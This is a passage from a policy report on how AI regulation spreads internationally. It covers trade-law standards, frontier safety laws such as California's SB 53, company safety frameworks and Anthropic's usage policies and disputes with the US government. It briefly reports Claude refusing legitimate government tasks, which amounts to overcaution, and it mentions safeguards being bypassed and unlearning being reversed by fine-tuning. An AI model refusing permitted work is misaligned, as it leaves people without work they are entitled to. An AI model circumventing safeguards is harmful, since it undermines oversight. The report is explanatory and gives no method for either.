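Kenya would find it hardest to prove that ISO/IEC 42001 achieves the EU's aims. Peru had to show that an extra word on a tin prevents confusion, whereas Kenya would have to show that a general management standard protects job applicants' rights as well as the EU wants. The Commission prepared its defence against that claim when it rejected the standard. Kenya would have a stronger case with a narrow, measurable standard. If ISO and IEC published a test for the accuracy of software that reads chest scans, and a government insisted on its own incompatible test, the dispute would be much more like the one about sardines.

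Even a government that wins its case might find the ruling hard to enforce. The WTO's Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. The EU and some other governments have agreed on a substitute for disputes among themselves, but in other disputes the losing government can stall a ruling by filing an appeal that nobody can hear.

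The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade may influence AI rules mainly through how officials draft them. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues a legitimate aim and follows a relevant international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A Ugandan ministry writing rules for medical AI therefore has a legal reason to copy the relevant ISO/IEC standard. This gives the people who write the standard influence over rules even in countries that took no part in writing it.

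### Who writes the standards

The committee that produced ISO/IEC 42001 has an American secretariat, and its chair, Wael Diab, serves until the end of 2027, according to ISO. The secretariat organises the work and can affect its pace, but it does not give the United States extra votes. Each country has one vote, according to slides by Diab.

China has become the most active participant in ISO and IEC overall. United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) found that China's leadership positions in technical committees grew five- to seventeen-fold over a few decades, while American engagement levelled off or declined. The figures cover every subject the two bodies handle, including shipping containers, so they are weak evidence about AI. The report also concludes that China's rise mostly matches its growth in innovation, that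 European countries hold more than their share of positions, and that nobody has yet visibly captured either organisation. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* covers a body closer to AI, the parent committee for information technology. China sent 29 experts to the meeting, which just over 100 delegates attended, but it was held in Chengdu, and a host can easily send a large delegation.

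JTC 21, the European committee, has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). It does not publish their names. The campaign group behind Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they took part:

| Background | People | Share of those found |
|---|---|---|
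| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter (about 13 people) for American ones. Microsoft and IBM had four representatives each. All four representatives of Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

The European Commission, by contrast, cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The two results may be compatible if some of the "independents" are consultants, whom the campaigners counted with business. Neither is a full count, and the Commission admits it has no official statistics. It also points out that an association of small businesses, rather than a large technology company, leads the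 working group for the quality management standard.

Counting people probably understates the influence of multinationals. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes an expert who saw people from seven countries make the same point and later learned that they shared a manager. Companies that already have an internal policy can also offer it as the first draft of a standard. American companies can thus help write the details of EU law without their government's involvement. The EU has tried to limit this influence, reportedly leaving a third standards body, ETSI, out of the AI work because American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

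The dispute over the committee's secrecy ended, for now, on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission properly reviews standards before approving them. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

### How practice becomes custom

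The usual test for customary law comes from the International Court of Justice's 1969 judgment in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases. West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands about how to divide the seabed. A 1958 convention favoured a line equally distant from the neighbouring coasts, which would have given Germany a small share because its coast curves inwards. Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the equidistance rule had become customary law and bound Germany anyway.

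The court rejected this by eleven votes to six. It said that a treaty rule can become custom in so short a time only if state practice is extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule specially affects. States must also act in the belief that the law obliges them to. The "frequency, or even habitual character of the acts is not in itself enough", since governments observe many courtesies almost without exception but do not consider them legally required. Denmark and the Netherlands had cited about fifteen boundaries that followed the equidistance rule. The court discounted more than half because the states involved were, or soon would be, parties to the convention and so were presumably applying the treaty. In the other cases, it found no evidence that the states had felt legally bound.

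The same judgment accepted that a coastal state has rights over its continental shelf, the shallow seabed that extends from its land. That rule began on 28 September 1945, when President Truman proclaimed that the United States regarded the natural resources of its shelf as subject to its jurisdiction and control. At the time, most states claimed only a narrow belt of sea, and no general treaty gave them the seabed beyond it.

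Other governments soon copied the claim, Mexico within weeks and Argentina in 1946. In 1947 Chile and Peru claimed the water as well, out to 200 nautical miles, and the United States objected. In 1951 an arbitrator in a dispute over Abu Dhabi's oil still thought the doctrine had too many gaps to count as established law. States then wrote it into the 1958 convention, which entered into force in 1964. In 1969 the court described Truman's proclamation as the starting point of the law on the subject.

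The United States began this process but did not control it. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea confirmed coastal states' rights over the shelf and gave them control of fishing out to 200 miles, which was much closer to what Chile and Peru had wanted. The United States never joined the convention. It still relies on customary law for its shelf, and in 2023 it announced limits that added about a million square kilometres of seabed.

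A state can escape a new custom by objecting clearly and continually while the rule is forming, and by continuing to object afterward. In a 1951 case about Norwegian fisheries, the court said that a supposed ten-mile limit for closing off bays would in any event not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it. Objecting for the first time after the rule has formed is too late, and silence can count as acceptance if a state had reason and opportunity to react. Persistent objection therefore suits governments with enough lawyers to notice what others are claiming. The United States could easily keep objecting to an emerging AI rule, but Uganda might not hear of it in time.

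### Can commercial adoption of AI rules count?

The Nairobi company does not create customary international law by selling its European version in Kampala, because no state has acted. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on the subject, concluded in 2018 that the conduct of companies does not itself create custom, although it can help to explain what states are doing. Even if every software company followed the AI Act everywhere, a court deciding whether its rules had become custom would still need to know what governments did and why.

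Domestic copies of the Act are state practice, but they are far from virtually uniform. Even Vietnam and South Korea left out major parts of the Act, and the United States and China, which any such rule would specially affect, have no equivalent of it. The 27 EU members apply the same text because the EU treaties oblige them to, so a court would probably discount them as it discounted the parties to the 1958 convention. Vietnam's government also has not said that international law required it to pass an AI statute.

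Customary law is harder to prove when governments comply under pressure. A government that ratifies a treaty under economic pressure has still consented to it. With custom there is often no such act of consent, so a court has to infer from a government's behaviour that it felt legally bound. The Dutch government's licences for lithography machines are state practice, but if the government was also avoiding a threat, they are much weaker evidence of that belief.

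Self-interest does not prevent a custom from forming if governments also treat the practice as law. The states that copied Truman also acted out of self-interest, because they wanted oil, but they publicly claimed a legal right and others accepted the claim. The Netherlands, by contrast, justified its controls by its own public security and never said that it had a duty to follow American policy.

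Declarations by states could provide evidence of such a belief. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a US-drafted resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote. But the resolution mostly encourages governments to act, so a government can accept it without accepting a duty to do so.

The nearest parallel to Truman's claim is the legal right the United States has publicly claimed to control foreign goods made with American technology. China claimed a similar right in 2025 but soon suspended the claim. If more governments made such claims and the rest stayed silent, the right could become customary law. European governments protested the American claim in 1982, and Dutch and EU leaders are protesting now. Even if ASML obeys every American rule, these protests have legal value because they make it harder for the United States to argue that other states have accepted its jurisdiction.

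## How do safety rules for the most advanced models spread?

Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and most of them are based in California. A law on how they develop a model affects everyone who later uses it, so California can influence AI in Kenya without a treaty or a threat to close its market. Its law on catastrophic risks, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and a similar New York law, the RAISE Act, follows in January 2027. Both laws mostly turn policies the companies had already written for themselves into legal duties, and they don't do much about Chinese models that anyone can download.

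### Rules at the place of development

The Nairobi company might build its recruitment software on Claude instead of training its own model. SB 53 requires Anthropic, in San Francisco, to publish and follow procedures for testing its models and limiting catastrophic risks, so the model that ranks applicants in Kampala would have been through those procedures. If they stop a model from helping someone make a weapon, people in Uganda benefit too. They won't make the ranking fairer, because SB 53 covers dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. SB 53 places no obligations on the Nairobi company, and Kenya would have no claim if California repealed the law.

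The EU can influence Anthropic mainly because the company wants to sell in Europe, and Anthropic could respond by offering a European version or leaving the market. It could not escape California's SB 53 by turning away Californian customers, because its offices and staff would still be in the state. It also can't easily comply for some customers only, because it trains each leading model once for the whole world. Protecting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, from theft protects them regardless of where the customers are.

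In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) name California and the US federal government as the two jurisdictions best able to bind the leading developers. Singer was a lead writer of the policy report that the California law, SB 53, draws on, but the claim is hard to dispute. A developer that moved to Texas would still be covered when it released a new model in California, so escaping the law would also mean giving up Californian customers.

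Other states rely more on developers wanting access to their markets. According to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, from 2027 large developers may not operate their most advanced models in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement there. A company could in principle avoid that rule by not operating those models in Illinois.

### From company policy to law

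The industry calls the most capable models "frontier" models. A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy for testing these models and limiting severe risks from them. The table shows how these policies became law.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Main requirements | Who enforces it | Taken from company practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company frameworks, 2023 | The company that writes one | Test for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards to match | The company itself | Everything |
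| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies that signed | Publish a framework, withhold models with unacceptable risks | Nobody | The idea of a framework |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Signatories, mainly with models above 10^25 training calculations | Send a framework and model reports to the EU, report serious incidents | EU AI Office, under the AI Act, since August 2026 | Frameworks, capability tests, model reports |
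| California's SB 53, January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, mostly with revenue over $500 million | Publish a framework and follow it, report incidents | California's attorney general | Frameworks, whose methods each company still chooses |
| New York's RAISE Act, January 2027 | As in California | As in California, with more detail and faster reports | New York's attorney general | As in California |

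Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. In most frameworks, the company makes conditional promises. For example, if tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have certain protections in place before it releases the model. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards because their tests could not rule out such help (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*), although no American law required them to.

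The Seoul commitments, made at an international summit in May 2024, are soft law, but they seem to have had some effect. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. The EU's rules for general-purpose models were also about to apply, so the increase can't be attributed to the Seoul commitments alone.

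The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties bind any company that puts such a model on the EU market. The Act gives little detail on how to fulfil them, so the EU's voluntary Code of Practice supplies it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, and must still convince the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

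Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. It does contain specific terms that signatories and regulators can check. For instance, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release. Signatories must normally use outside evaluators, but may do without them if the model is similar to one already considered safe or if they can't find qualified experts.

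SB 53 leaves more to the companies. It requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, but does not specify the tests. Breaking the framework can cost the company up to $1 million per violation. The company may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California's penalties are small compared with those under the AI Act, which can reach 3 per cent of revenue, or about $300 million for a developer that earns $10 billion.

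California's SB 53 requires more public disclosure than the EU's Code. It makes large developers publish their frameworks, while the Code requires them to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce risk. Someone in Nairobi can therefore learn more about Anthropic's procedures through California's rule than through the EU's.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release models that posed too great a risk, but lawmakers dropped that provision from the version in force from January. The final act requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Illinois has added a yearly independent audit from 2028, which will check whether a company followed its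 procedures, not whether its models are safe.

### Did Europe export these rules?

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine texts, including the Seoul commitments, the EU Code, six state bills and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine call for a safety framework, risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks and some public disclosure. CSIS doubts that this overlap is a Brussels Effect, noting that the American threshold of 10^26 calculations dates from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, before the EU had settled its own rules for general-purpose models.

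Its alternative explanation is "coevolution", in which largely the same companies, academics and campaign groups worked on all the texts. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter Californian bill. After the governor vetoed it in 2024, Bengio chaired a working group on the EU Code. This is good evidence that ideas travelled in both directions, but it doesn't exclude European influence, which CSIS also accepts as possible. A company already preparing a framework for the EU had less reason to fight a Californian law that required one.

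The laws also differ more than their similarities suggest. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that three models exceed California's threshold and about fifteen more exceed only the EU's lower one. Companies rarely publish the figures behind such estimates, so the true numbers are probably higher, but the EU clearly covers more models. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the American laws leave out.

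Industry had a large part in deciding which provisions survived. The bills that became law mostly reflect what companies were already doing, while compulsory shutdown mechanisms and bans on risky releases were dropped. California's SB 53, which borrowed from documents written by AI companies in San Francisco, then became a model for other states, and New York moved its own text closer to it.

### How good are the frameworks?

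Because SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, the law is only as strict as those promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks published after Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored zero on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent on one it fully met. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked the results for consistency.

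Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 and Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | With every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
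| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows that a typical company could triple its score by copying promises its competitors have already made. This is harder to excuse than the low scores themselves, since the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods.

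Many of the promises are also too vague to enforce. Companies write that they "may" pause development, or set thresholds with words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Some judge their own risks relative to their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise. xAI included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests.

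SB 53 might make this worse by giving developers a reason to word their promises vaguely. A company can be fined for breaking a promise, and a vague promise is difficult to break. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

The study has limits. It assesses documents, not conduct, so a careful company that publishes little can score below a careless one that promises a lot. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind in this ranking but does far worse in others that also count research and published test results. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores predate the version of Anthropic's framework published in February 2026.

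### Chinese developers

Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments, but none had published a framework when SaferAI made its assessment. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the commitments or published a framework. Both joined separate Chinese industry commitments in December 2024, which covered safety testing and transparency but were less specific about when to hold back a model. The closest Chinese equivalent to the American documents was a framework with risk thresholds that a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025.

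The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) shows how much the two sides now have in common. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to it, as did SaferAI and a researcher from Cambridge. For risks that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance. However, it represents the views of its writing group, and contributing did not commit any company to a framework.

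Foreign influence probably explains some of the vocabulary in the Chinese commitments, which came seven months after the Seoul commitments. Many of the same experts take part in discussions on both sides. There is little sign of foreign pressure, and Chinese developers already have to satisfy their own government before they offer a chatbot to the public. EU law could give them a commercial reason to adopt similar safety practices, since a Chinese company that sells a sufficiently large model in Europe has the same duties there as OpenAI.

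### What Washington has done

The federal government has no law like SB 53. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme to assess the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Earlier drafts had proposed a longer and stricter review. Five leading developers have separate testing agreements with the Commerce Department's AI centre. In late September the White House added another voluntary text, the Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies accepted internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

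The US government also used a much stronger power, export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under controls that covered everyone outside the United States and all foreigners inside it. Anthropic responded by switching off access worldwide. A single letter to a company in San Francisco had cut off customers in every country, which no European regulator could have done. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

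The same government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Political pressure has sometimes been enough to stop a bill from passing. A Utah bill with the same thresholds as SB 53 failed in February 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

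Congress could override state law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but the bill's Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes, and Trump could veto the bill. If Congress did replace SB 53 with something weaker, people in Kampala would lose whatever protection it gives them, and their government would have had no say in the decision.

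### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a federal law with five main rules, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists:

- Developers would assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees.
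- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

States could still pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

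David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help an established company by holding back its rivals. In August 2026 he repeated the charge against an earlier proposal for an AI regulator, which he said Amodei supported. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him comparing the regulator to the DMV, the office where Americans queue for driving licences. He said that models would wait in line for their tests and China would win.

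Whether the November plan would amount to regulatory capture depends on who would have to comply. If Congress used California's thresholds, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt from most of the duties, though it might become subject to them just as it began to compete with Anthropic. Testing delays are a more serious problem, because a regulator with too few testers could hold up every release by months. Amodei's answer to the point about China is to tighten controls on chips so that American companies can go more slowly. This would work only if the controls were effective, and Chinese developers have so far found many ways around them.

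### Which parts would reach other countries?

The rules on training would have the most complete effect abroad. If the government stopped Anthropic from training a model, nobody in any country could use it, and a 90-day wait would delay a new model for customers everywhere. Better protection against theft would also help everyone, since a stolen model could harm people in any country.

Tests before release would spread almost as well if the company sold the same model with the same safeguards everywhere. Many safeguards are filters that run alongside the model, so a company could switch them off for some countries, but it would have little reason to because one set is simpler to maintain. The tests might still miss problems that matter more elsewhere. For example, an American tester might check that a model refuses dangerous requests in English but never try them in Swahili.

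Rights to information and protection would mostly stay in the United States. Under SB 53, companies send incident reports to California's emergency services office, and Kenya's government has no right to see them. The law's special whistleblower protections cover employees based in California. A federal law like the one Amodei proposes would probably work similarly, with evaluators reporting to American officials. Those officials could also decide that a model was safe enough for Americans but not for foreigners, much as they did in June.

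### Models that anyone can download

A rule that applies where a model is developed does not reach developers elsewhere. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. If the Nairobi company replaced Claude with a model from DeepSeek, it could run the model on its own computers without involving any American company. In October 2025, DeepSeek's latest models were also below California's threshold, although US government tests had found them much easier to manipulate than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

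American law can set conditions before an American company publishes a model's weights, but neither the company nor the government can recall the copies afterwards. Users can also remove the safeguards. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this.

In late 2025 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, SB 53 can keep a dangerous capability behind safeguards for some months before a similar model without safeguards becomes available for download. Software companies could use that time to fix weaknesses found using the new models. The EU can fine a Chinese developer that offers its model in Europe, but a fine would not remove copies already downloaded elsewhere, such as in Kampala.

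China's government is best placed to regulate these models. If it required DeepSeek and Alibaba to test for dangerous capabilities before publishing any weights, the rule would affect users in Nairobi without Kenya's consent, just as SB 53 does.

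## Where do private companies' rules fit?

If the Nairobi company builds its recruitment software on Claude, it has to follow Anthropic's rules as well as governments' rules. Anthropic decides whether the company may use the model, what it may use it for, and which requests the model refuses. These rules do not bind a state unless it becomes a customer or writes them into its own law. Most people follow them because they want the product, so they are largely a case of influence-sustained dominance. But contract law enforces some of them, and the US government can override them.

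### Terms, access and refusals

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a product. Customers accept it when they sign up, and the provider can close their accounts or sue if they break it. An applicant in Kampala is not a party to that agreement and usually could not enforce the policy if the Nairobi company ignored it.

A company can also refuse to sell to a country or a type of customer. Those it turns away have no contract with it, so they owe it no contractual duties and usually have no right to complain. Most legal systems let businesses choose their customers, subject to laws on discrimination and monopolies.

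Companies can also impose rules without an agreement, through how a model behaves. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, or run filters alongside it, and the refusals affect everyone who uses it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions that staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025. It refused some of their prompts until Anthropic and its partners adapted it to the agency's work. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software can regulate people much as law does. A refusal blocks a use directly instead of forbidding it, though users often find ways around the block.

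### One usage policy for the world

Anthropic's general usage policy applies in every country where it sells Claude. The version that took effect in September 2025 treats hiring as a high-risk use, so a qualified person must review the model's recommendations and the people affected must be told that AI was involved. The review resembles the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require, and it already applies in Uganda. But Anthropic limits these requirements to products whose output goes directly to consumers. The Nairobi company sells to employers, so it probably doesn't have to comply, and the policy does little for the applicant in Kampala.

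Anthropic also relaxes its terms for some customers. By January 2026 its policy for the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the surveillance limit did not protect people in Kampala. A Kenyan ministry could ask for its own exceptions, but it would have much less to offer in return than the Defense Department.

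Anthropic could also police the Nairobi company's use of Claude more closely than the American military's. Its filters can detect harmful use of the commercial model as it happens and sometimes stop it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the policy covering the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see directly how the department used Claude.

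### The ban on Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but Chinese companies were using it through subsidiaries elsewhere, many of them in Singapore, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* announced a ban on companies whose ownership puts them under the control of a country where Anthropic does not sell, "regardless of where they operate". The ban includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries.

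If a Chinese company bought 60 per cent of the Nairobi company, the Nairobi company would have to stop using Claude, even if its staff and customers stayed the same. With a 40 per cent stake, whether the ban applied would depend on who controlled the company, since Anthropic's text gives majority ownership as only one example of control. A Chinese citizen working for a German employer could keep using Claude, because the ban depends on a company's ownership, not a person's nationality.

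Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help intelligence services. It also feared that these companies would use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, to catch up with American developers. The announcement cites no law requiring the ban and presents it partly as foreign policy, saying that AI should serve American and allied strategic interests. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reports that the ban could affect hundreds of millions in revenue, and that no major American AI company had publicly excluded customers by ownership before. Anthropic evidently accepted a cost, although keeping rivals from copying its models also helps its business.

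Later that month, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a similar ownership test, extending its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. In November 2025 it suspended the change for a year as part of the trade truce with China, but Anthropic's ban did not depend on the truce. Anthropic had written a rule affecting businesses in Singapore before the US government wrote a comparable one, and neither Anthropic nor the government needed Singapore's consent.

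### The dispute with the Defense Department

The Pentagon could resist Anthropic's terms far more easily than a subsidiary in Singapore could. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible.

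On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

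| | District court in California | Court of appeals in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Winner | Anthropic | The department, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | Officials were punishing Anthropic for its criticism | The department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks |
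| Effect | Permanently blocks the first designation | Lets the department remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their defence work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and denied Anthropic a fair procedure. She noted that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her conclusion that the measures were "illegal and baseless", but the department remained free to choose another supplier.

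The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with that decision, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, but held that the statute before them does not require a bad motive. They focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges also cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, though Anthropic had later resolved those cases.

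ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She has the better argument about the two limits in dispute, because they were contract terms and Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of stopping an officer who ignored them. The majority's concern makes more sense for model behaviour, since a commander cannot contest a model's refusal in the middle of an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute makes the government's case more generally, arguing that a supplier able to withhold or change critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

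Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the petition because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work, but the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

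Any limits the department had accepted came from its contracts as a customer for Anthropic's models, not from a duty the United States owed Anthropic as a state. It could have let those contracts end and bought from someone else. It also had powers that only a home government has, such as threatening to compel supply. If Kenya's defence ministry disliked the same terms, it could refuse to buy Claude or ask parliament to ban it in Kenya, but it could not make a company in San Francisco provide a different version.

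### When a company carries a state's rule

Companies also apply rules that a government has written. Since November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has in effect required chip sellers to find out whether a data centre in Nairobi, for example, rents computing power to Chinese companies. A seller that checks this is applying American law abroad. It may design its own questionnaire, but it cannot exempt a customer from the rule.

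*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals to make cloud companies identify their customers, much as banks must, keep records, and enforce rules on AI. This would be easier for training than for everyday use, because a company that trains a large model is a big, identifiable customer, while a finished model may receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other software.

In June 2026, Anthropic had to enforce US export controls that barred foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying, so Americans also lost access, although the order didn't bar them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concludes that AI companies must now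 consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the US government imposed the controls after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to work with officials on security for the restricted models and future ones, and to report malicious use. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. It also cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic had added a safeguard to Fable. If Fable now refuses a request from a user in Nairobi, the user can't tell whether the refusal reflects Anthropic's own judgement or its negotiations with the US government.

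Anthropic has thus written its own rule about Chinese ownership and applied a government rule about foreign nationality. A practical way to tell such rules apart is to ask whether the company could legally drop them. Anthropic could have dropped its ownership ban when it announced it, but it could not legally have ignored the June order. Its later commitments fall in between, because Anthropic agreed to them while the government kept the power to punish a breach.

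### The four tests

The tests that separate treaty obligations from other rules give these results:

| Test | Usage policy | Access ban | Model behaviour | State rule carried by a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes a duty, and to whom? | Customer to company | Outsiders owe none | Users owe none | Company to its home state |
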